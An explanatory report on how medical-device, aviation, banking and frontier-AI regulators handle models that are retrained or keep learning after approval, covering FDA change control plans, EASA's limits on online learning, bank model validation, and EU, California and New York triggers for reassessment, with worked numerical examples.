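Most of the changes in the right-hand column alter what the device is for or who it is for. A plan must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also thinks most changes to a device's indications for use, which state more specifically which patients and conditions it is for, would be too hard to assess in advance.

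Deviating from the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction. A maker will usually also need a new submission to change the plan itself.

These rules leave less room for vague drafting than the AI Act does. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. If a plan has problems that the maker can't fix, the FDA may still authorize the device if the maker withdraws the plan.

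The guidance is weaker on how an update to one device affects others. It only suggests that makers consider whether they need to test the software alongside equipment that uses its output. Such testing could catch a problem like the one with the recalibrated surgical risk scores.

### Can a medical device update itself?

The guidance covers changes that software makes to a model automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". A change is manual if it needs a person's input, review or decision at some step. If a device retrained every night but waited for an engineer to approve each version, its updates would count as manual. The FDA's term therefore depends on who releases an update, not on whether the training data come from use.

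The FDA says it "will consider" plans for automatic updates, but warns that they are more complex. It suggests that makers set clear limits on these updates. According to Paulsen's slides, the FDA would also look at how specific the planned changes can be for an adaptive algorithm, how the maker will monitor performance across sites, and how labels will be kept current when no one releases the updates by hand.

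Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked. The FDA has authorized more devices and plans since, so this may no longer be true in December 2026. But Fibresolve's update retrained a locked model, and none of the FDA's six hypothetical devices clearly updates itself without human involvement.

One likely reason is the difficulty of collecting enough test cases. Suppose the intensive-care monitor detects 90% of episodes of instability, and its maker wants to measure this to within 2 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence. The number of confirmed episodes it needs is roughly

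n = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 864.

A hospital with three episodes a night would take 288 nights to collect them. If the model changed every night, it would by then be hundreds of versions past the one the maker set out to test. The maker could collect enough data in about three nights by pooling it from 100 similar hospitals, but only if all of them used the same version. If each hospital's model learned separately, each model would need its own test.

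The maker could reuse an older set of test cases every night, but developers might then learn too much about it. The guidance includes a question about how the maker will prevent this. An old test set would also miss any drift in the hospital's patients.

Some duties assume that a device has recognizable versions. For example, if a device carries a unique device identifier on its label, a new version or model of it needs a new identifier. Manufacturers can easily do this once a year, but it is much less clear how the rule should apply to a device whose model weights change overnight, or when such a change creates a new version.

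*Regulatory and scientific frameworks* says that an authorized plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning" and does not cover new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

### Which version does a new device have to match?

A device that has changed under its plan may later become the 510(k) predicate for a competitor's product. Section 515C(c) requires the competitor to compare its product with the device as it was before those changes.

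As a simplified example, suppose the FDA would accept a new device whose sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) is up to 2 percentage points lower than its predicate's, and that every device's plan allows sensitivity to fall by another 2 points after clearance. The FDA clears device A at 90% sensitivity, and updates lower it to 88%.

Without the rule, device B could use the updated A as its predicate and get clearance at 86%. Updates could then lower B to 84%, and device C could get clearance at 82%. With the rule, B is compared with A's original 90% and needs at least 88%. C is compared with B's original 88% and needs at least 86%.

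The rule stops losses under one company's plan from lowering the standard for the next company. Some losses can still accumulate. In this example, C is 4 points worse than A, but those 4 points come from comparisons the FDA made itself, and a reviewer could refuse to go any lower. The modified version of a device can also become a predicate once the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

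The rule benefits patients less when the predicate improves. If updates raise A's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, a competitor still has to match only the original 90%. The FDA may not always want to require the higher figure, though, because a plan's updates may be tuned to particular hospitals.

Losses can also build up across versions of a single product, so the FDA asks makers to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. Suppose a monitor starts at 90% with an allowed loss of 2 points, and successive versions score 89%, 88.5% and 87.5%. The last is only 1 point below the version before it, but it fails because it is 2.5 points below the original. The AI Act does not explicitly require the vendor of an applicant ranker to make such comparisons.

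### Why so few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had such plans. The first plan dated from the third quarter of 2023.

They also checked whether each plan reported four elements, which differ slightly from the four in the FDA's modification protocol. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, gives the results:

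| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The study examined public reporting, and a maker can leave confidential details out of a public summary, so the findings don't show that the FDA authorized more than a quarter of these plans with a part missing. The FDA's list of what such summaries should include covers the planned changes, the tests and how users will hear about updates, but not the impact assessment, which may be why that element appeared least often.

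The gaps still matter because hospitals can act only on what they are told. Among plans that described how users would be notified, 70% relied on changes to labels or instructions, 33% on messages in the device's interface, and 30% on direct correspondence. The FDA recommends that manufacturers with an authorized plan disclose it on the device's label and warn that updates may change the device's performance. This should help correct the belief that an approved device does not change, but only if users see the warning, and a doctor may never reread the instructions for a familiar device.

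The simplest explanation for the low number of plans is that the system is new. Congress created the legal basis at the end of 2022, and the FDA finished its guidance for AI only in December 2024, when two of the study's three years were almost over. Companies had designed many of the devices before they knew what a plan should contain. If this is the main reason, a noticeably larger share of devices authorized from 2026 onward should have plans.

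Many companies may also have little use for a plan. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, stressed that plans are optional and that companies can keep submitting changes one at a time. Changes that don't need a submission don't belong in a plan. A company that expects to make one significant change in five years may reasonably prefer to wait, especially since it will know much more about the change by then.

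The work of preparing a plan probably matters too. A company has to do it before knowing whether it will ever need the change, and the FDA has to be satisfied with every modification in the plan. A small company short of money may not want to risk delaying its first product for the sake of a possible second version. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *PCCPs* that Paulsen, at an industry meeting in October 2025, advised companies to approach the FDA early and give reviewers enough detail to feel confident. This is good advice, but it also shows how much preparation a plan takes. The FDA Group's newsletter cited a ProPublica analysis that found the FDA's device center had lost more than 20% of its staff, which probably made early consultation harder in 2025.

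Lack of regulatory experience seems a weaker explanation for the low use of plans, since Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained them. The researchers concluded that some barriers remain unidentified and called the low use a possible "missed opportunity" to improve devices.

Whether it really is one depends on what companies do without a plan. If they submit each significant change to the FDA, patients get improvements later, but each change is reviewed separately. If they put off retraining because a submission is too much trouble, a model may stay in use after its performance has declined. We can't tell from the count of plans which of these is happening. The system is new, a plan takes effort, and the need for one is limited. Together, these reasons seem enough to explain most of the low figure.

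### Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada

The EU's AI Act and Medical Device Regulation both apply to AI medical devices, but their rules are not fully aligned. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker manages changes through its quality system under the supervision of a notified body.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* finds no direct equivalent of the AI Act's "substantial modification" in the device rules. The EU's guidance on significant changes to devices (MDCG 2020-3) applies only to older devices still on the market under transitional arrangements. The AI Act also does not specify how much detail is required, and the article treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model outside the EU.

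A company that sold the ventilator software in both the United States and the EU would face different requirements for retraining it. In the United States, one authorized plan would cover the retraining. In the EU, once the AI Act's rules for medical devices apply in August 2028, the company could avoid a new assessment under the Act by describing the same retraining in its documents. It would still have to find out whether its notified body wanted to review the change under device law. A well-written US plan would be a useful starting point for both EU processes, but it would not authorize the retraining there.

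The United Kingdom and Canada are closer to the American approach. In 2023 their device regulators and the FDA published guiding principles for change plans, under which planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. The three regulators had earlier agreed on ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which is to monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining. Shared principles make it easier for a company to prepare one plan for several countries, though each regulator still decides under its own law.

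More countries may now follow. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a final document on change plans on August 6, 2026. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, the document covers only software changes, although the forum sees potential for wider use. The American law already covers planned changes to devices that contain no AI or software.

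## How do aviation and banking rules treat models that keep learning?

Aviation regulators currently keep models that learn in operation out of certified safety systems. Banking regulators let banks use such models and rely on the banks to check them. Neither has adopted anything like the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

### Learned AI and learning AI

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and their equipment. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses "learned AI" for a locked model and "learning AI" for one that keeps changing in operation. The agency avoided the term "online learning" because people could confuse it with the internet.

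A manufacturer can still release new versions of a learned model, including ones trained on flight data, but each version has to go through safety assurance, the work of showing that its risks are acceptable. The time this takes limits how often the manufacturer can update the model.

The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning model, so safety assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It regards such assurance as a research topic. It also says learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

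Aviation rules hold the designer responsible for how a system performs, and the FAA warns against describing AI as a copilot or colleague because this blurs who is accountable. If a model changes after delivery, the designer is still responsible for behavior it no longer directly controls.

### Why certification needs a fixed item

Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that finds the runway during an approach. With conventional software, engineers start from what the aircraft must do, derive what the camera system must do, and continue down to individual pieces of code. They can trace each piece of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. If they change some code, these links help them work out which tests to repeat.

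Nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a neural network serves, even if the weights never change. The FAA therefore concludes that existing guidance on tracing software to requirements does not work for learned models, and suggests extensive stress testing as part of the solution. If the weights change, the company can't trace which earlier test results still hold, so in principle it has to repeat all the tests. This makes a learning model harder to certify than conventional software that changes equally often.

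The required failure rates make matters worse. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a guide for drone pilots, gives the aviation meaning of "extremely improbable" as less than once in a billion hours. To show this by testing alone, with 95% confidence and no failures along the way, a manufacturer would need about

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. Manufacturers therefore combine tests with evidence about how they designed and built the system, and all of this evidence applies to one configuration. If the whole fleet received new model weights every night, it would fly each version for only about 8,200 hours.

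### Europe's limits on online learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) based its March 2024 guidance on "learning assurance". A developer must show that it has found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model performs well enough on data not used to train it. EASA also said it would initially accept machine learning only in less critical functions.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that would apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. In a statement quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that online learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments" at this stage. Developers are to train models offline and introduce updates through controlled, documented changes. In-service monitoring checks for declining performance and new risks, but the model does not correct itself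 in response.

According to 120magl, the proposal leaves online learning systems out of its scope, along with systems whose failure could be catastrophic. A manufacturer of a learning system would have no accepted method for showing that it was safe, and would have to persuade EASA from scratch. This differs slightly from a permanent ban, because EASA could later lift the exclusion by adding a method. The specifications are not yet final, since EASA (2026) still described them as a proposal in a paper for a September conference.

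In June 2026, EASA published a draft expanding its guidance to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which people may supervise remotely or not at all. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model to learn in flight. A developer can train the model in a simulator, freeze its weights, and certify the result. Cursor's coding model, by contrast, gets its rewards from people using the product.

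*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, explains how the draft deals with the lack of links between requirements and weights. The developer declares the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain weather and types of runway, and shows that it performs well within them. But because these conditions only describe the inputs, a system whose weights change can stay within them and still behave in a way that nobody has tested.

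### The unfinished industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have had a joint committee on AI since 2019. Its main project is a standard for developing machine-learning systems and showing that they are safe. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The first edition covers only models that developers train offline on labeled examples and that do not adapt afterwards, according to the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). It therefore will not help a company certify a model that keeps learning. The edition also stops at level C on aviation's criticality scale, which runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and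 a model that changes every night does not fit that description.

The standard is also late. An older EUROCAE page gave a target of December 31, 2025, and the committee's August 2025 slides gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026. The first SAE ballot alone produced about 1,800 comments, so another delay would not be surprising. The committee plans a report on reinforcement learning for June 2027, but none of its listed documents is specifically about learning in operation. For now, the FAA works out requirements with companies project by project.

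### How banks validate a model

Banks use models to estimate losses, detect fraud and decide who gets a loan. US regulators set out how banks should manage the risk of error in April 2011, in guidance known as SR 11-7. They replaced it in April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other bank regulators issued jointly. Both versions divide the checking of a model, called validation, into three parts:

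- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design, assumptions and data.
- **Outcomes analysis** compares its predictions with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring** looks for changes in customers, products or markets that make the model less reliable.

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of defaulting within a year. The bank expects 400 defaults and gets 480. If borrowers default independently, chance would usually move the total by no more than about 40, so the model is probably wrong. The bank could adjust the model's output by hand, rebuild the model, or recalibrate its predictions to fit recent results. The simplest recalibration would multiply every prediction by 1.2, giving 4.8%.

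Banks normally validate a model before first using it, but the 2026 guidance allows for cases where an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validating it. The bank should then limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. An airline could not carry passengers with an uncertified flight-control system, however urgently it needed one.

The guidance is also much weaker than a certification rule. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies say they will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice.

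### Models that recalibrate themselves

A bank could have software recalibrate its default-prediction model every month without anyone's approval. This would keep the model up to date as the economy changed, but it could also hide a problem.

In the example, the extra 80 defaults might all come from one town where a factory closed. If 1,000 of the borrowers live there and 12% of them default, that is 120 defaults. The other 9,000 still default at 4%, which adds 360, for a total of 480. Recalibrating everyone to 4.8% therefore makes the overall prediction correct, but the model now overstates the risk for the 9,000 and greatly understates it for the 1,000 in the town. A bank that monitored only the total would think the recalibration had worked.

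The US agencies knew that self-updating models raised special questions. In March 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and other regulators asked for comments on how financial institutions used and controlled AI, including "dynamic updating", their term for AI that updates itself, sometimes without human involvement.

The 2026 guidance has no separate rules for models that keep learning. It mentions that a bank may recalibrate a model that performs badly, and it ties the timing of validation partly to how often and how extensively the model changes. It does not specify how many small recalibrations amount to a new model. SR 11-7, which it replaced, called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but the 2026 guidance leaves the timing to the bank.

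A careful bank would therefore validate the recalibration procedure along with the model. It could decide in advance which data the software may use, how much it may change the predictions, and when a person must intervene. It would also compare predictions with outcomes for separate groups of borrowers. And it would compare the current model with both the original and the previous version, as the FDA asks device makers to do. The guidance allows all of this but does not specifically require it.

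The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) takes a similar approach in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce the remaining risk. The PRA expects banks to monitor their models' performance against limits they set and to consider recalibrating or replacing a model that falls short.

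SS1/23 does not ban models that recalibrate themselves, but separate capital rules require a UK bank to get the PRA's permission before it makes a material change to an approved capital model. The bank therefore has much less freedom to let these models update themselves.

### Generative and agentic AI

The 2026 US guidance does not cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or agentic AI. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance does cover other machine-learning models, so it applies to a fraud model that retrains every night but not to a customer-service chatbot with fixed weights. An opinion piece in American Banker criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out the risks of agents themselves.

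The agencies plan to request information about generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, described the request as still planned.

*U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that routine bank examinations already include questions about AI governance, outside vendors and kill switches. In fall 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an executive order, but it covers ordinary uses such as fraud detection and customer service (OCC, 2026).

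The framework suggests that banks base the strength of their controls on what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Aviation's criticality levels follow much the same logic, but regulators there draw far firmer conclusions from it.

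### Why the two industries differ

Much of the difference comes from how severe a failure can be. A flight system's error can kill everyone on board, while a bank can usually absorb the cost of some bad loans. The gap in severity is smaller when many bank models fail together, and under the US guidance, banks should consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. A wrongly refused mortgage can also seriously harm the applicant, even if it costs the bank very little.

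Mistakes are also easier to reverse in banking than in aviation. A bank can restore last month's model, refund a blocked payment or reconsider an application. An aircraft manufacturer can restore earlier software too, but that cannot undo a crash.

The speed of feedback is a less convincing explanation, because the US guidance leaves the bank in charge whether feedback is fast or slow. Banks learn about card fraud quickly because customers report payments they did not make. But a loan may take years to go bad, so a model that recalibrated every month could change many times before the bank knew whether its first decisions were right.

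These factors also vary within each industry, as four uses of AI show:

| Use | Cost of a mistake | When the mistake shows | Current treatment of learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the runway | Possibly a crash | Perhaps only in a rare accident | EASA's proposal excludes it |
| Predicting when aircraft parts need maintenance | An unnecessary or late repair | Often at the next inspection | The FAA mentions systems that learn over time |
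| Detecting card fraud | A blocked payment or stolen money | Days or weeks | US banks may use it and monitor it |
| Predicting loan defaults | Bad loans or unfair refusals | Months or years | US banks may use it and monitor it |

The FAA is very cautious about models that learn on board an aircraft, but it describes learning as an advantage in maintenance, where inspectors can check a part before the aircraft flies again.

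Aviation and banking regulators also oversee different things. Aviation authorities approve a product that a manufacturer will sell to many airlines, so they need to know exactly what they have approved. Bank supervisors oversee an institution that often builds its own models, uses them and sees the results. Supervisors can ask the bank to keep checking its models, but this works only if the bank looks for the right problems and is willing to stop using a profitable model when it finds a problem.

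## Do the rules for the most capable AI models assume fixed weights?

The EU's rules for the most capable AI models do not assume fixed weights, because a developer's duties continue as long as the model is in use. California's and New York's laws and the White House's voluntary testing plan depend more on a developer releasing something new, and a model that changes in small steps may never count as new.

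Under these rules, a developer may have to test or report again when it releases a new version, when it has used a certain amount of computing power on training, when a set date arrives, or when tests show that the model's abilities have changed. These triggers work differently, as the example of a hypothetical model shows.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot's model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and then trains it further every night on that day's conversations. Each night's training takes 3 × 10²³ operations, or 0.1% of the original training. On release, the model solves 40% of the tasks in a hacking test, and its score rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. The daily change is too small to notice, but after a year the model solves 76.5% of the tasks.

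### The EU counts every version as the same model

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which are not subject to its test for substantial modification of high-risk systems. Developers must document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

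The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts as one model. They do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the initial training that gives it general abilities. Anything the developer later does to the model, whether before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle. The law firm Orrick reads this to mean that a developer's own changes never create a new model (*Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025).

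The daily model would therefore remain the same model in law, however much it had learned. The developer must still keep the documentation up to date and assess systemic risks continuously, so its duties don't end with the version it tested.

The approach oddly favors older models. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and this extra time covers a model's whole lifecycle. A model released in July 2025 could have learned every day since then and still have the later deadline, while a new model with the same abilities would have had to comply from the start.

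A model can also reach the 10²⁵ threshold while in service. If a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and used another 10²² a day, it would reach the threshold after about 100 days. The guidelines tell developers to track computing power throughout a model's lifecycle, and the Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

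It is less clear which operations count. Recital 111 of the Act refers to computation that improves a model "prior to deployment", which, taken literally, would exclude learning from use. The European Commission's guidelines are broader and count, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. They also count computation used to generate private synthetic data for training. If the daily model learns from its own answers to users, the computation used to produce those answers could arguably count too, and it might be much more than the nightly training uses. The guidelines do not discuss this case.

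### When the EU expects a new report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of models with systemic risk a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Before release, a developer that has signed the code sends the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as a serious incident, access to new tools, or a material change in the model's capabilities after further training.

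On a hacking test, a gain of 0.1 points is not material, but a gain of 20 points surely is. The code partly addresses where to draw the line by making the developer list foreseeable conditions under which its explanation would no longer hold. The developer of the daily model could write that the risks would need a new assessment at a score of 50%, which the model would reach on day 100.

The developer would notice only if it kept testing. The code requires quick, often automated tests between full assessments. The developer sets when to run them, based on time, training computation, stage of development or similar measures. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment.

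If a deliberate change requires an updated report, the developer must finish that report and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. A model updated daily would go through 28 versions in those four weeks.

The developer could stop the nightly updates when the score reached 50% and wait for the results. Or it could test many versions in parallel and release each one four weeks late, but the delay would make learning from use less effective. Cursor, for example, found that its training works best on data from the current weights.

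It is also unclear whether automatic learning counts as a "deliberate" change. The developer chooses to retrain the model every night, but not what the model learns. If the change is not deliberate, the developer only has to update the report within a reasonable time after noticing the problem, and can keep the model in use in the meantime. The stricter interpretation, which treats the change as deliberate, seems better because releasing new weights is a decision even when software carries it out.

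As a simpler safeguard, the code requires developers to update the report for their most capable models at least every six months. The daily model would score about 58% after six months. Developers can skip this update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed.

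The exception for similarly safe models could have let small changes add up. It requires scores no higher than the reference model's, but allows a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. If each day's version could serve as the reference for the next, a model updated daily would qualify indefinitely. The code mostly prevents this by requiring the reference model to have been fully assessed, unless it was on the market before the code was published in July 2025.

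A developer's argument that yesterday's version has gone through one, because the Commission regards it as the same model that passed on release, would defeat the code's purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signatories agree to interpret the code in light of that purpose.

### Companies that retrain someone else's model

The EU's rules are different if another company changes the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only its modification, unless the original posed systemic risk, in which case the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

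Suppose a startup licenses the chatbot's model and does the nightly training itself. After 334 nights, it has used more than a third as much computation as the original training, which makes it a provider if successive updates add up. The guidelines do not explain whether they do, and the test refers to computation used for "the modification". If each night counts separately, the startup never becomes a provider. Adding the updates up makes more sense, because otherwise any company could avoid the rule by splitting one large modification into small ones.

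If the startup doesn't know how much computation was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations, which the startup would pass on night 12. A developer that keeps its training figures secret could therefore lower its customers' threshold by a factor of 30.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* predicts that companies will meet the one-third test only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines describe the test as primarily forward-looking, since companies may spend more on modifications in future. They add that control over the weights may help determine who made a modification, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service. The question of who made a modification could also arise when a company retrains models for its customers, as Trajectory does.

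The Commission chose a relative threshold because larger models need more computation to learn from the same amount of data. This is fair to small companies that modify small models. But the threshold measures how much computation went into a change, and a small amount of training can have a large effect.

### California and New York leave the definition to developers

California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model that started slightly below the threshold could come under the law if it kept learning for long enough.

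California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

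SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. For the daily model, three reasonable-sounding definitions give very different results:

| The developer's definition of "substantially modified" | Reports in the first year after release |
|---|---|
| Any new set of weights | 365 |
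| A gain of at least 5 points over the previous version | 0 |
| A gain of at least 5 points since the last report | 7 |

Few people would carefully read any of 365 reports a year, but if there were none, the public would have only the assessment from when the model scored 40%. The last two definitions both use 5 points, but only one compares the model with a version the public has read about.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger and also leaves its definition to large developers. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amendment's bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the question. New York's financial regulator may be able to set a common definition, because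 the law gives it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Some duties in both states apply even when there is no new version. Large developers must review their frameworks every year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These duties would apply to the daily model too, but none of them guarantees that anyone will test the version the public is using.

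### The companies' own triggers

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Several early frameworks measured change by "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute doubled. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures are examples of triggers, not a guide to current policy.

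If the daily model's training methods did not improve, it would take 1,000 nights to double its training computation, 3,000 to quadruple it and 5,000 to reach six times the original amount. At its current pace, it would solve every task in the hacking test after 600 nights. Only the time limits in Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's frameworks would have led to a new evaluation in the first year.

OpenAI's April 2025 version instead covered incremental updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability. This would catch a sudden jump from one night's training, but it is less suited to the model updated daily, whose individual gains are all small and, after a few months, expected.

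### The White House's review before release

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that created a voluntary 30-day window for reviewing advanced models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could give national security agencies early access to the systems most capable of cyberattacks. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a release. It asks for previews of powerful *new* models before the public gets them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

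If the daily model counts as new only once, the agencies will examine it when it scores 40% and may never see it again. If every version counts as new, each night's weights would need a 30-day review, and the agencies would have about 30 versions under review at any time. A voluntary program could deal with this sensibly, for example by asking for a fresh preview every few months, but we can't tell whether this one does.

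In late July, it was still unclear what counted as a frontier model, according to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026). The White House announced on August 3 that it had finalized the testing framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). As of September 10, it had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

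One known detail of the White House's AI vetting plan is that it would exempt lower-cost "open" models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Outsiders can retrain a model whose weights are public, so the plan probably exempts from vetting many of the models that other companies will adapt through use.

### Which triggers would catch the daily model?

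| Trigger | Examples | When the daily model sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a version | SB 53, the RAISE Act, the White House plan | Every day or never, depending on what counts as a new version |
| Computation spent | The EU's one-third test, early company frameworks | After 334 nights for a startup that retrains the model, if the nights add up; after 1,000 nights for a doubling |
| Elapsed time | The EU code's six-month update | Twice a year, however much or little the model has changed |
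| Measured change in capability | The EU code's rule on material changes | When a test shows a large enough change from an earlier version |

The time limit is the crudest of these triggers and the hardest to avoid. A developer can argue about what counts as a version or which operations to include, but not about whether six months have passed. However, a model may change a great deal in that time. The daily model gains 18 points in six months, and the risk could be much greater with a model that learned faster or learned one dangerous skill in a week.

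A measured change is the trigger closest to what regulators care about, but it is the only one that requires someone to have tested the model already. A developer that relies on it alone may not discover that a new assessment is due. A sensible rule would combine quick tests on fixed dates with a full assessment if the results exceed a limit.

### How to tell whether a modified model is new

Test scores vary by chance, so a small change is hard to detect. Suppose the hacking test has 400 tasks and the model solves somewhat under half of them. The difference between two versions is then clearly more than chance only if it is at least about

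1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 400) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 percentage points. The daily model takes 70 days to improve that much, so the test would show the change only if the developer compared new versions with the original, as the FDA asks device makers to do, and not just with the day before.

In a report for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model's behavior has to change before the law should treat it as new. They proposed either measuring the change directly or estimating it from the effort that went into the modification. Their report, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, does not represent the Commission's position.

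They would apply the same standard whether the developer releases a retrained model or the model learns while in use. They would not count a chatbot's memory as a change to the model, though they accept that the memory may change the AI system as a whole.

#### Comparing behavior directly

One direct method gives each version a score for several broad abilities and adds up the differences. If C₀ is the original's set of scores and C₁ is the modified model's, the distance between them is

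d = |C₀,₁ − C₁,₁| + |C₀,₂ − C₁,₂| + …,

with one term for each ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure partly because small changes add up properly. If every ability keeps moving in the same direction, the distance from the original after a year equals the sum of all the daily distances.

The total can hide a large change in one ability. Suppose a regulator calls a model new when the total exceeds 3.5. One update raises four abilities by 1 point each, so the total is 4 and the model counts as new. Another update raises one ability by 3 points, so the model does not count as new, although this update may be more dangerous. A regulator could use the largest change instead, but that measure would miss a broad improvement made up of smaller gains.

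Broad scores can also miss changes that matter greatly to safety. A model might keep all its abilities but become more likely to help with a crime. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding measures of such tendencies, but leave the details to later work.

Another direct method compares answers to individual questions. Suppose two versions each answer 80 of 100 four-choice questions correctly, and give the same answer to 90. If their answers were independent, with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on about 65, since

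0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 0.65.

The method reports how much of the remaining possible agreement the versions reach:

(0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.71.

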